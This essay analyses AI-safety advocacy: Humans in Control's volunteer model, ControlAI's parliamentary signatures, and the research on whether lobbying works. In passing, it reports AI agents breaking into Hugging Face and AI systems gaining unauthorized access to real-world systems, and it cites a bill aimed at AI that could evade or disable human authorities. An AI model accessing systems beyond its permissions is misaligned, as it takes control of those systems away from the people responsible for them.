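Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026, and Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as executive director in August. The group wants the winner of the 2028 presidential election to take executive action on AI early in 2029. In the longer term, it wants a verifiable international agreement that nobody will develop superintelligent AI without strong scientific evidence that humans can control it.

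Humans in Control uses what organisers call a snowflake model. Paid staff recruit and train volunteer leaders, who each recruit and run a team. Some team members then become leaders and start their own teams. Volunteers give talks and run local chapters, and they will question candidates as the election approaches. The group concentrates on states that vote early in the presidential primaries, where candidates spend a lot of time with small audiences. For example, it advertised its November event on New Hampshire Public Radio's calendar, and New Hampshire traditionally votes early.

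Retention matters in this model because a team can dissolve when its leader quits. Suppose staff train ten leaders and each recruits eight volunteers, for a total of 90 people. If half the leaders quit by spring and their teams dissolve, 45 people remain, but the running total of sign-ups is still 90. For the network to keep its size without constant work by staff, each leader has to produce, on average, at least one new leader who stays. Below that rate, paid staff must replace the people who leave, and the group is reduced to a few staff and a long list of mostly inactive contacts.

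Timing makes retention even more important, because someone who hears a talk in November 2026 and then drifts away will not be there when a candidate takes questions in early 2028. Humans in Control says that forming teams has shown only that people are willing to take part. Its harder tests are whether volunteers stay, take on real responsibility and build teams that carry on without close direction from staff. When it made its announcement, it thought it was too early to judge but believed it was on a good path.

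Retention is a sensible test for an organisation that will need people two years from now, and it is harder to pass with one good week of publicity. But it measures the group's health, not its influence. A few hundred volunteers could keep meeting until 2028 without influencing any candidate. The group lists several ways it could fail, including growing too slowly for the election and failing to earn trust across party lines.

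### Extinction first, or children and jobs?

The group also worries that people may care about the harms AI does now without wanting to organise around the loss of human control. The campaigners' main disagreement centres on this possibility. The warning that AI could kill everyone comes early in the book and in PauseAI's campaigning, while FLI's advertisements and Humans in Control start with children, work and everyday accountability. All four efforts ultimately aim to limit superintelligence, so the dispute is mostly about strategy: what to tell people first, whom to recruit and how much time the campaign has.

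One argument for starting with concerns close to home is that AI's risks often feel too abstract or distant for people to connect with unless they hear human stories, as Waging Nonviolence (2025) put it. Trippenbach and colleagues reached a similar view from their surveys and recommended a campaign about jobs and children. There are also practical arguments. A campaign that begins with extinction has to find most of its members and meeting places from scratch, while unions, churches and parents' groups already have both, are used to turning out, and have their own reasons to worry about AI.

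Campaigns on nearer harms can also appeal to someone with the power to grant their demands. Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026) describes the parents' rallies against Google and quotes a mother of three who organises with a coalition asking New York for a two-year pause on generative AI in its public schools. The city has already imposed a one-year moratorium for many younger pupils. A school district can grant a request like this within months, while a treaty on superintelligence needs the agreement of at least the United States and China. Just over a week before the rallies, Google announced that it would switch off its AI tools for school systems unless administrators turned them on, so the rallies cannot have caused that decision, though earlier organising may have.

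But what a campaign wins depends on what it asks for, and this is a stronger argument for talking about extinction. The national website for the 20 October walkout was full of quotations from AI researchers and executives about losing control of AI or AI killing everyone, but local reporters found students and residents with other priorities. At Florida A&M University, they talked about surveillance. In Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*, the Denver organiser asked for a statewide moratorium and rules for data centres, and a student in Golden mentioned cheating, the climate and jobs for programmers. Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) quotes the head of the state teachers' union asking for "educators, not ed-tech". Three local reports are a small sample of more than 50 planned sites, and reporters like a local angle.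 Even so, if Colorado banned data centres, companies could build them in another state and keep working towards superintelligence.

The book calls for a treaty, arguing that even a national ban would fail because development would continue elsewhere. Someone who has heard only about the risks chatbots pose to children has no obvious reason to support that treaty, and could reasonably feel that the campaign had succeeded once chatbots became safer for children. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* advises people who fear extinction or a permanent loss of control to say so directly when they write to their representatives, so that politicians don't lump them in with people who have broader complaints about AI.

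In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, the podcaster Liron Shapira talks to Brendan and Randan Steinhauser, two conservative organisers who want stricter AI rules. They see protests against data centres as a way to build a coalition that leads to regulation of superintelligence. Shapira is sceptical of such protests and of small legislative steps, and asks whether political momentum will bring action quickly enough. A coalition that needs ten years to get from campaigning on electricity bills to securing a treaty would be fast enough if superintelligence were thirty years away, but of little use to anyone who expects it within five.

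Leading with extinction has its own drawbacks, but a campaign can avoid some of them by not asking supporters to be certain that extinction will happen. In the discussion under *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, one commenter had pledged to march despite disagreeing with the book's central claim, and suspected that its wording put off many others who would rather nobody built superintelligence. That seems right, since a person who puts the risk of extinction at 5% has ample reason to want a ban, yet the organizers explain their demand on the march page by saying that everyone will die.

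The surge of volunteers in the week of Coxon's warning also suggests that warnings of extinction can mobilise people when they come from a credible insider during a run of alarming news. But 681 volunteers is still a small number compared with the membership of a teachers' union, and a campaign can't control when the next insider resigns.

Frieda Lurken of Pull the Plug, who helped organise the London march, told Transformer that the two kinds of concern "don't have to be played out against each other". That is true of a march, where people can carry different signs, but it is harder in a meeting with a lawmaker, who will want to know which bill to support. FLI promotes both messages by running family advertisements alongside a petition against superintelligence, but this works only if some of the people drawn in by the advertisements go on to support the petition.

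Campaigns could measure whether people who join over other issues later act on superintelligence. Humans in Control already tries to connect child safety, job losses and surveillance to catastrophic risks in its talks. It could ask new volunteers why they joined, then count how many of those who cite children or jobs later ask a candidate about superintelligence. If few do, the broader coalition may still win good rules for schools and chatbots, but it will not bring the treaty much closer.

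## How many lawmakers has ControlAI won over, and what does the number show?

By 5 May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement on superintelligence. The group began approaching them in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament, and only about three of its staff worked on British lawmakers. That is a good result for a small group with an unfamiliar cause. It is harder to tell how many of the 125 the group persuaded and what they will do next.

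### From a cold email to a bill

ControlAI copies the way companies manage sales. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, describe breaking a distant goal into steps that staff can count, so that even a new graduate can work on raising one number. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

ControlAI's staff first write to parliamentarians they have never met to ask for a meeting, and then give a briefing. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, covers 140 introductory briefings that she gave between September 2024 and February 2026. She spoke to parliamentarians in 126 of them and only to their staff in the other 14. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

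At the end of the briefing, the campaigners ask the lawmaker to sign. They later ask signatories for a public statement, such as a speech or an article, and then for parliamentary action, such as a debate or an amendment. García Martínez began raising these later requests earlier in her briefings after one parliamentarian stopped her halfway through to ask how to help with the problem.

By her account, the first ten supporters were the hardest to get. The number then rose steadily to 40 or 50, after which supporters started introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange. She is roughly describing what political scientists call cue-taking, in which a lawmaker adopts the position of a colleague they trust.

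ControlAI also has an online tool for writing to lawmakers. Andrea Miotti reported in March 2026 that more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used it to send over 160,000 messages. British subscribers to the group's mailing list had sent a little over 10,000 emails by May, and *How Effective Is ControlAI's Parliamentary Outreach* estimates that these alone led five to ten parliamentarians to sign. That is 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signature, although the emails may also have made some MPs more willing to accept a meeting.

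### What a signature commits a lawmaker to

The British statement asks for much less than ControlAI wants. It opens by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chiefs have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A lawmaker can agree that these people said so without sharing their fear. The statement then praises specialised AI for science and medicine, and asserts that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

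LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) points out that Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto. A Labour MP who signs is therefore asking the government to keep it. The statement doesn't mention a ban or name a bill, and signing it doesn't commit anyone to vote for anything.

Signing still carried some risk, at least at first. When ControlAI showed its draft to several MPs and staffers, they all predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". Over a hundred people have since signed it.

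But signatories can want different things. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026). She also wants superintelligence formally recognized as a security threat, with guardrails. These goals are compatible with the statement but fall some way short of a worldwide prohibition.

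ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada is stronger than the British one because it calls for the country to negotiate an international ban on developing superintelligent AI, with checks on compliance. A Canadian lawmaker's signature is therefore better evidence of support for ControlAI's actual goal than a British lawmaker's.

### The British count, month by month

| Date | Reported figure |
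|---|---|
| May 2025 | 84 parliamentarians met, about one in three supporting |
| December 2025 | More than 100 signatories |
| March 2026 | More than 110 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125, of whom 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures |
| 30 July 2026 | "More than 125" |

The campaign had about 28 signatories by May 2025 (one third of 84), a gain of about five a month. It then gained about ten a month until December, when Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reported the hundredth signatory. From December to May 2026 the rate fell back to about five a month. García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", which fits 2025 well, but signatures were already slowing when she wrote it.

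One explanation is that the most sympathetic lawmakers had already signed. Another is that staff had moved on to harder requests. Both could be true. Miotti and colleagues mention adding a second measure, the number of public declarations about extinction risk or preventing superintelligence that lawmakers make after a briefing.

The July figure is hard to interpret because Scotland and Wales held elections on 7 May, two days after the count of 125. Some of the 32 signatories from devolved legislatures may have lost their seats or retired, and new signatures could have masked their departure. A running total of everyone who ever signed overstates how many can still vote on legislation.

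### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI's Canadian campaign has depended mostly on one person, Samuel Buteau. He briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year and, according to ControlAI, more than 120 in just over nine months, including 34 in February 2026. By November 2026, the group reported that it had briefed over 135 lawmakers and had over 40 public supporters.

The 40 supporters come from far fewer separate decisions. One version of the Canadian list has 13 entries, and in one, Martin Champoux signs for every MP in the Bloc Québécois. The party won 22 seats in the 2025 election, so that entry accounts for about half of the supporters. If the Bloc votes together on AI, his signature is worth as much as 20 separate ones and was much quicker to get. But dividing 40 by 135 doesn't give a conversion rate, because a Bloc MP could be on the list without having met Buteau.

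Miotti and colleagues offer Canada as the best proof that an ordinary recruit can repeat the British results, because Buteau, their staff member there, had no experience in policy. But Buteau was not an ordinary recruit, because he had worked in AI for more than ten years and had been a senior safety scientist at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, where he worked directly with Yoshua Bengio. A Canadian senator may well be more willing to meet Bengio's former colleague than a new graduate.

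ControlAI's work in Germany is at an earlier stage. It has one staff member there, and the German version of its *Campaign Statement* lists one named supporter, Matthias Mieves. According to its text, "Canada should negotiate" the ban, so ControlAI evidently copied the Canadian page and hadn't finished adapting it.

The American figures are for meetings. ControlAI has met 18 members of Congress and briefed more than 90 congressional offices. Miotti and colleagues say this took about one staff member five months, while *How Effective Is ControlAI's Parliamentary Outreach* gives nine months with slightly more staffing, which would nearly halve the monthly rate. Miotti wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026) that ControlAI had also shared a draft bill with offices in both parties.

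### How the ranking changes with the denominator

To judge whether 125 signatories is a lot, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Three of them are useful for comparing signatures in Parliament. Zero Hour has sought support for a Climate and Nature Bill since 2020. The People's Pledge campaigned in 2011 for a referendum on leaving the EU. Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask in 2005 to call for a binding climate law. It persuaded 412 MPs to sign an early day motion, which lets MPs show support but is rarely debated.

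The comparison credits ControlAI with winning over about 94 parliamentarians a year, or 31 for each person working on Parliament, and calls its campaign one of the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics. The figure of 94 is 125 signatories divided by 16 months and scaled up to a year. But the 125 include the 32 members of devolved legislatures, and the other three campaigns' totals include none.

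Reworking the published numbers gives these annual rates:

| Campaign | All lawmakers | Westminster only | MPs only | All lawmakers, per parliamentary staff member | All lawmakers, per member of total staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 94 | 70 | about 35 | 31 | 6–10 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 87 | 87 | 17–29 | 15–22 |
| Zero Hour | 45 | 45 | 35 | 22–45 | 3 |
| Big Ask | 118 | 118 | 118 | 6–12 | about 1 |

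ControlAI ranks second by total signatories and third by signatories at Westminster. Counting only MPs, it is level with Zero Hour and well behind the other two. MPs are arguably the right group to count, because the Commons can override the Lords on most bills. ControlAI's Westminster supporters are split almost evenly between the two houses, so about 46 of the 125 are MPs.

The comparison ranks direct briefings above Zero Hour's method, pressure from constituents, in support won per parliamentary staff member, but the ranking depends on small differences in estimated staffing. Zero Hour had "~1–2" such staff. If it had two, it recruited 22 lawmakers a year per staff member, compared with ControlAI's 31, but if it had one, it recruited 45. Counting only Westminster signatures, ControlAI's figure drops to 23, and Zero Hour is ahead unless it had nearly two staff. Zero Hour also had more than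 75,000 registered supporters, whose unpaid work this measure leaves out.

Total staff is a fairer measure of effort in one way, since briefings depend on colleagues who write materials and run websites. Per staff member, the People's Pledge did about twice as well as ControlAI. But ControlAI's staff were also working on other countries and on publicity, so this comparison understates how well its British campaign did.

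Annual averages also favour young campaigns, because the easiest supporters sign early. If ControlAI's total was still about 125 at the end of July, its average had dropped from 94 a year in May to just under 80. Its starting date is also uncertain. The comparison uses December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September and systematic work to November. Counting from September would lower the May average to about 75 a year, or 56 at Westminster. The Big Ask's average probably understates how quickly it gained support, because its 412 signatures are spread over the three and a half years it took to get a law, and many MPs probably signed much earlier.

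The least convincing comparison is between ControlAI and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign, which got 1,152 local councillors to sign a pledge in about two months of 2025. The two groups' reach is described as "surprisingly close", at 8.9% of all parliamentarians for ControlAI and 6.8% of all councillors for the Palestine campaign. But ControlAI took eight times as long, so the Palestine campaign was about six times as fast in percentage terms. The 8.9% also looks too high. It implies a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians, which is roughly the size of the two Westminster chambers together, but a quarter of the signatories sit elsewhere. Counting only the 93 who sit at Westminster gives 6.6%. Councillors are also easier to recruit than MPs, as the comparison acknowledges, so the two campaigns are hard to compare at all.

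The other four campaigns are even harder to compare with ControlAI's. The Conservative Environment Network and Results UK count members of groups they have run for 15 and 40 years respectively, the Net Zero Scrutiny Group is made up of MPs who write open letters, and Greenpeace collected pledges from voters.

The comparison rates the commitment ControlAI asks for as high, the same as Zero Hour's, because signatories take a public position on a controversial and technical subject. But Zero Hour asks MPs to back a particular bill, which seems a greater commitment. Signing an early day motion commits an MP to almost nothing, so the Big Ask's lead should count for much less. The People's Pledge benefited from a cause that already had many committed supporters. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's instructions by voting for a referendum, a kind of test that no ControlAI signatory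 has yet faced.

ControlAI did start with fewer advantages than the others. It had no insiders among its founders and no celebrity supporters, and almost no legislators anywhere had signed a statement on extinction from AI. But I don't think public support should be counted as absent too, as it is in the comparison.

 

Parliament had already discussed binding rules on AI, although extinction was a new subject there. Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety in 2023, and Labour had won an election on a manifesto that promised the regulation proposed in the statement.

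### Would they have signed anyway?

Two members of Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include some of ControlAI's staff, wrote the comparison. Their figures for the campaign come from ControlAI's reports and staff, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on the draft. They disclose all of this, call it "an obvious potential conflict of interest" and say they published the work openly so that others could criticise it. Readers can therefore redo the sums above.

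lgonza and the co-author chose eight well-known and relatively successful campaigns. ControlAI's good recruitment result is meaningful because the comparison is demanding. But a set of successes can't show how often campaigns collect a hundred signatures and then achieve nothing. Even within this set, they credit only the Big Ask with a law and only the People's Pledge with contributing to constitutional change. Zero Hour has nearly twice as many signatories as ControlAI but has not secured an Act of Parliament.

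The conversion rate of about 48.5% has a different weakness, the lack of a comparison group. ControlAI sensibly leaves out existing supporters and anyone who signed without a meeting, but lawmakers who accept a meeting may still be friendlier than those who ignore the email. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Britain lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among its supporters, and ControlAI also names Lord Clement-Jones, who once chaired a Lords committee on AI. Their knowledge of the subject makes their support valuable, but it also means they might have called for regulation anyway.

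The rate rose from about one in three in May 2025 to nearly one in two a year later. The briefings may have improved, but supporters had also begun introducing colleagues, and people tend to introduce those they expect to agree. The earlier figure may also have included lawmakers whom the later one leaves out.

The conversion rate also does not explain the whole total. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by May 2026. If every meeting had been a first briefing with a lawmaker who was not yet a supporter, a rate of 48.5% would give about 78 signatories. The other 47 or so must have signed by email, signed before their meeting began or already supported the cause. Some of them may have followed a colleague whom ControlAI had persuaded, in which case the conversion rate understates its influence, while others may have agreed with the campaign already.

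ControlAI caused all 125 signatures in the sense that the statement would not have existed without it. The more important number for policy is how many signatories would otherwise have stayed silent or opposed binding rules. ControlAI could have estimated this by inviting lawmakers in random order, much as political scientists have done in experiments on other briefings.

García Martínez acknowledges two outside causes. Sexualised deepfakes made the harms of AI harder for MPs to ignore, and rapid progress in AI made the subject feel immediate. Other campaigners were also active. The Labour contributor to LabourList who called for a ban in December 2025 had recently signed an open letter from AI experts and public figures, and cited it in proposing the ban.

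lgonza and the co-author concede that it remains to be seen whether parliamentary support will turn into policy, and that briefings may not be the best method overall. They plan to study other groups that use the same approach, to separate the method from ControlAI's own skill. They nevertheless conclude that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective options for anyone worried about extinction. Their evidence is about the speed of recruitment, so it cannot support a conclusion that also depends on what signatures achieve.

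ControlAI's own estimates have the same gap. Miotti and colleagues put the chance of an international ban at about 10% with a budget of $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million. A reader commenting on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* objected that nothing explained why the higher figure was 30% rather than 3% or 0.3%, and quoted a footnote saying that the probabilities came "mostly" from gut feeling. Another replied that people in that community often use such numbers to express confidence. That is fair, but donors should then read the figures as a measure of ControlAI's confidence, not as a forecast based on its record.

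### After the signature

Far fewer lawmakers have taken the later steps. When ControlAI had 120 British supporters, it had counted 21 statements that met its definition of a public declaration. Even if each came from a different signatory, fewer than one in five signatories had made one. The group started counting declarations later than signatures, so the share may grow.

The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026 that dealt with superintelligence, one specifically about an international moratorium. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* claims that the group "sparked" both. The group probably had some influence through its contact with peers, but peers had other reasons to raise the subject. The following month, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath argued for a moratorium in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He names ControlAI as part of a broad coalition, but also relies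 on warnings from the head of MI5, the government's AI Security Institute and the chief executive of Google DeepMind.

In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, tabled amendment NC12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He drafted it with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened large-scale harm to life, critical infrastructure or national security. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

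*How Effective Is ControlAI's Parliamentary Outreach* calls the tabling of NC12 the first time Parliament had "considered" binding powers of this kind. That is premature, since the paper also notes that the House had not yet considered the amendment by 5 May. An MP can table an amendment even if it has no prospect of winning a majority.

Sobel went further on 8 September, when he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. It would make developing superintelligence a crime punishable by large fines or prison, restrict work leading up to it and oblige the government to seek a global ban. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can displace, evade or disable the human authorities responsible.

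The bill is the clearest case of ControlAI's influence, because two outside sources, Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), report that ControlAI drafted it. Without the campaign, it would almost certainly not exist. But it is unlikely to become law, because Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill. According to Pinsent Masons, such bills very rarely pass without government backing and parliamentary time.

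The best sign that support is deepening came in October. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a legal ban and pursue an international agreement. That is about three quarters of the number at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May. If most of them are the same people, many signatories were willing to go further, contrary to what sceptics expected. But they did so after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, so we can't credit the briefings alone.

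Burnham has since warned that the world is at a "tipping point" with AI, but he has not adopted the ban. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI needed four guardrails: human control, transparency, independent oversight and measures to keep it from malicious users. He wants the G20 countries to sign a compact on AI in November 2027. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) shows him relying on the AI Security Institute's assessment. ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office, but that was before Burnham took over, and his guardrails are closer to ordinary regulation than to a ban.

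### Industry's 530 meetings with ministers

Ministers largely decide which bills get time in Parliament, and AI companies meet them far more often than ControlAI does. Using official disclosures for the five quarters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, industry had 314 meetings, or about five a week, and outnumbered other groups by 8.7 to 1.

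The figures for that department are slightly inconsistent, though the imbalance is large either way. It held 350 such meetings in all, which leaves 36 for everyone outside industry and gives the ratio of 8.7. But the same analysis counts only 28 non-industry meetings when it compares them with the 37 for Google and DeepMind.

But 530 to one does not measure how much each side lobbied. ControlAI mostly briefs backbench MPs and peers, who don't have to disclose their meetings, so the count leaves out nearly all its work, along with any meetings companies had with the same backbenchers. The industry total combines meetings held by over 50 organisations, and it counts a discussion about building a data centre the same as an attempt to block a law. lgonza and their co-author admit that this is "not a true like-for-like comparison" and that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. Their count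 supports the narrower point that ControlAI has built its support mainly among people who can ask for a law but can't put one on the government's timetable.

### Hearings and a declaration in Canada

ControlAI claims that its briefings led to a series of hearings on AI risk in the Canadian Parliament. Official records show that its representatives spoke at several. Connor Leahy, its American director, and co-founder Gabriel Alfour appeared before the House ethics committee, where Leahy urged Canada to prevent the development of superintelligence there, according to evidence published by the House of Commons. Leahy also testified to a Senate committee on 15 April 2026.

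The records don't show whose idea the hearings were. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #24 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* lists Andrea Miotti alongside a former OpenAI researcher and the heads of two other organisations, AI Governance and Safety Canada and the Human Line Project. Any of them could have encouraged the committee to take up the subject. Canada's public lobbying register could show whether the members who proposed each study had met Buteau beforehand.

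The Canadian government's actions are harder to connect to ControlAI. In September 2026 the prime minister, Mark Carney, joined about 20 countries in a statement at the UN. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) quotes the statement's concern about AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", which clearly refers to events like that summer's breaches. In November, Canada signed the Paris call for AI safety and security with five other countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut systems down when things go wrong.

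No independent report found here credits ControlAI with either decision. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* attributes the November declaration to rogue AI agents and rapid technical progress, and notes that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Canadian AI pioneer, had called for such measures. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* (2026) questions what the declaration can achieve and doesn't mention the group either.

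There are plenty of other explanations. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) describes Coxon's public accusation that OpenAI and Anthropic were acting irresponsibly, AI executives' calls for a slower pace, and Carney's proposal for a global "technology stability" body. The government was also funding Bengio's work on safer AI.

ControlAI may have had some indirect influence, since its Canadian supporters include two former Liberal cabinet ministers, Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson. But the Paris call is voluntary, and the United States, China, Google and Meta haven't signed it. It is also a call for companies to test and disclose their most advanced models, whereas ControlAI's Canadian supporters signed a demand that nobody build superintelligence.

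## Do briefings and constituents' messages change what lawmakers do?

Briefings can change what lawmakers do, but the best evidence is for briefings by a member of the legislature's own staff. An outside advocate who gave lawmakers the same information had no detectable effect. Messages from voters have been more effective, though only in a few experiments in American states. Political scientists ran these studies with randomly chosen comparison groups, which ControlAI's figures lack, but none of the studies was about AI.

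### Three lobbyists and a staffer

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) describe four field experiments they ran in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. They worked with three lobbyists who already had good contacts among the lawmakers, and randomly chose which lawmakers would receive information about which bills.

Their first experiment is the closest to what ControlAI does, because it was the only one with face-to-face meetings. It took place in a southern state in March 2016 and covered 81 of the 99 members of the lower house. The lobbyist, a disabled veteran and former intern in the legislature who now campaigned on veterans' issues, met 22 of the 24 lawmakers he was supposed to brief. A staffer for the legislature's Veterans Caucus, a group of lawmakers interested in those issues, had the same information and met 25 of another 29.

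The legislature was considering 16 bills on veterans' issues, and each briefing covered four of them, again chosen at random. Camp and colleagues then checked which lawmakers had cosponsored each bill, meaning they had added their names as supporters. With 81 lawmakers and 16 bills, there were 1,296 chances to cosponsor. Lawmakers took 16.3% of the chances in the comparison group, 13.5% of those assigned to the advocate, and 26.7% of those assigned to the staffer.

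The staffer's lead of about 10 points exaggerates his effect, because two bills that were popular anyway happened to come up unusually often in his briefings. Suppose that briefings persuade nobody, and that half of all lawmakers will cosponsor bill A and a tenth will cosponsor bill B. If briefings are split evenly between the two bills, support afterward will be 30%. If three quarters of a staffer's briefings are about bill A, support after his briefings will be 40%.

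Camp and colleagues corrected for this by comparing lawmakers' decisions on the same bill. The staffer's effect then fell to 4.0 points (standard error 3.1), with a rough 95% range of −2 to 10. The advocate's effect was −1.2 points (standard error 2.1), with a range of about −5 to 3.

This experiment alone therefore doesn't show that the staffer changed anyone's mind. It also doesn't firmly show that he did better than the advocate, since the gap between them is 5.2 points with a standard error of nearly 4. Camp and colleagues conclude that lawmakers are cautious about information from lobbyists, but that conclusion needs support from other studies.

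The remaining three experiments took place in a northern state and concerned money for higher education. In 2016 and 2017, a private college's lobbyist asked nearly every lawmaker to tweet in support of two items in the state budget. Each lawmaker also received a one-page report on one of the two items, chosen at random. The report on college grants, for example, said that only half of the previous year's applications had received money and claimed that the programme had helped create 10,000 jobs. In 2018, the president of a trade association for colleges emailed roughly half of the lawmakers about student aid and did not contact the rest.

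| Experiment | Contact | Lawmakers | Support in comparison group | Support after contact | Adjusted effect in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, 2016 | Meeting with an advocate | 81 | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| South, 2016 | Meeting with a caucus staffer | 81 | 16.3% | 26.7% | 4.0 (3.1) |
| North, 2016 | Report by email, sent twice | 210 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| North, 2017 | Report by email and post | 206 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
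| North, 2018 | Email from a trade association | 196 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

The zeros in the last row don't mean that the result is certain. Nobody in either group tweeted, so there was nothing to compare.

These four failures are weaker evidence against briefings than they appear. Three of the tests used email, and an emailed fact sheet is a poor substitute for a conversation. The fourth covered only 22 meetings, all held by one man. Camp and colleagues reply that some offices clearly read the emails, because they wrote back, and that the lobbyists failed with different subjects and different kinds of contact. They also argue that small effects are to be expected because party leaders, journalists and voters all put pressure on lawmakers at once, and these pressures can't all have large effects of their own. A lawmaker therefore has to ignore most appeals most of the time.

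The lobbyists also arrived after other people had written the bills. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may have more effect earlier, when someone is drafting a bill or deciding whether to take it up. ControlAI's clearest success fits this suggestion, since the group drafted the bill that Alex Sobel introduced.

### Why the staffer may have done better

Stronger evidence that a staffer's briefings influence lawmakers comes from an experiment in the same southern legislature a year earlier. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) describes the experiment, which involved 76 lawmakers and 16 veterans' bills. Each lawmaker was randomly assigned four of the bills to be briefed on, and 74 received their briefing in person. Lawmakers cosponsored 13.5% of the bills assigned for their briefing and 8.1% of the others. After adjusting for differences between bills and between lawmakers, Zelizer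 estimated the effect at 5.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7, a result very unlikely to be due to chance.

The increase of about 60% amounts to only one extra cosponsorship for every 20 explanations of a bill. At four bills per meeting, that is about one for every five meetings.

Zelizer gave these briefings himself, as an intern for the Veterans Caucus, and he was also the staffer in the later experiment with the advocate, so both positive results depend on one person. The caucus had members from both parties, and Zelizer told lawmakers that it had not endorsed any of the bills, whereas the advocate was there to get them passed. Lawmakers may well have trusted the staffer more for that reason, as Camp and colleagues think. But the two men probably differed in other ways too, so comparing them can't show whether their jobs explain the result.

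One of the 16 bills had a serious drafting error, and Zelizer's briefings on it were critical. Lawmakers assigned to a briefing on that bill were about 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor it and about 17 points less likely to vote for it. Sponsors corrected the error, and the bill passed. Zelizer singled out this bill after the fact and the estimates are imprecise, so the result is only suggestive. But it suggests that briefings do more than remind lawmakers that a bill exists, since a reminder alone should not have reduced support.

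If trust in the source matters this much, campaigners on AI risk start at a disadvantage, because they are outsiders who want something from lawmakers. They might do better to give their material to a parliamentary research service or a cross-party group, whose staff could brief members without asking them to sign anything. But the campaign would then lose control of the message. An honest staffer would have to include the objections, and might persuade some members that the proposed law was badly drafted.

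### Dinners, phone calls and donors

Two other experiments summarised by Camp and colleagues suggest that lawmakers' support can depend on where lobbying takes place and who calls. Grose and co-authors (2022) studied lobbying of lawmakers' staff on an education item in a state budget. The lobbying raised lawmakers' public support by 12 points, but it worked only when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner, not when they talked in the capitol building. The dinner may have worked by giving the lobbyist more time, creating goodwill or both. In Yan's experiment (2020), a phone call from an interest group's employee made state lawmakers no more likely to support the group's bill, though Yan found some evidence that calls from constituents increased support.

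Campaigners need a meeting before they can brief a lawmaker. Kalla and Broockman tested whether mentioning donations helps them get one, in an experiment with 191 congressional offices. A political organisation asked each office to meet some of its members, all of whom were active campaign donors in the district, and randomly varied whether the request mentioned their donations. Senior policymakers made themselves available considerably more often when it did. If mentioning donations made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

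Kalla and Broockman measured access, not what the meetings achieved. But their result matters for a campaign that relies on cold emails, as ControlAI's does, because groups with donors among their members have an advantage in getting meetings. A count of meetings therefore depends partly on who is asking, since a hundred meetings are harder to get for an unknown group without donors than for a well-connected one.

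### Do lawmakers follow their colleagues?

Cue-taking may explain why ControlAI's recruitment got easier once supporters began introducing colleagues, but it is hard to measure. If two friends sign the same statement, one may have persuaded the other, or they may have become friends because they think alike.

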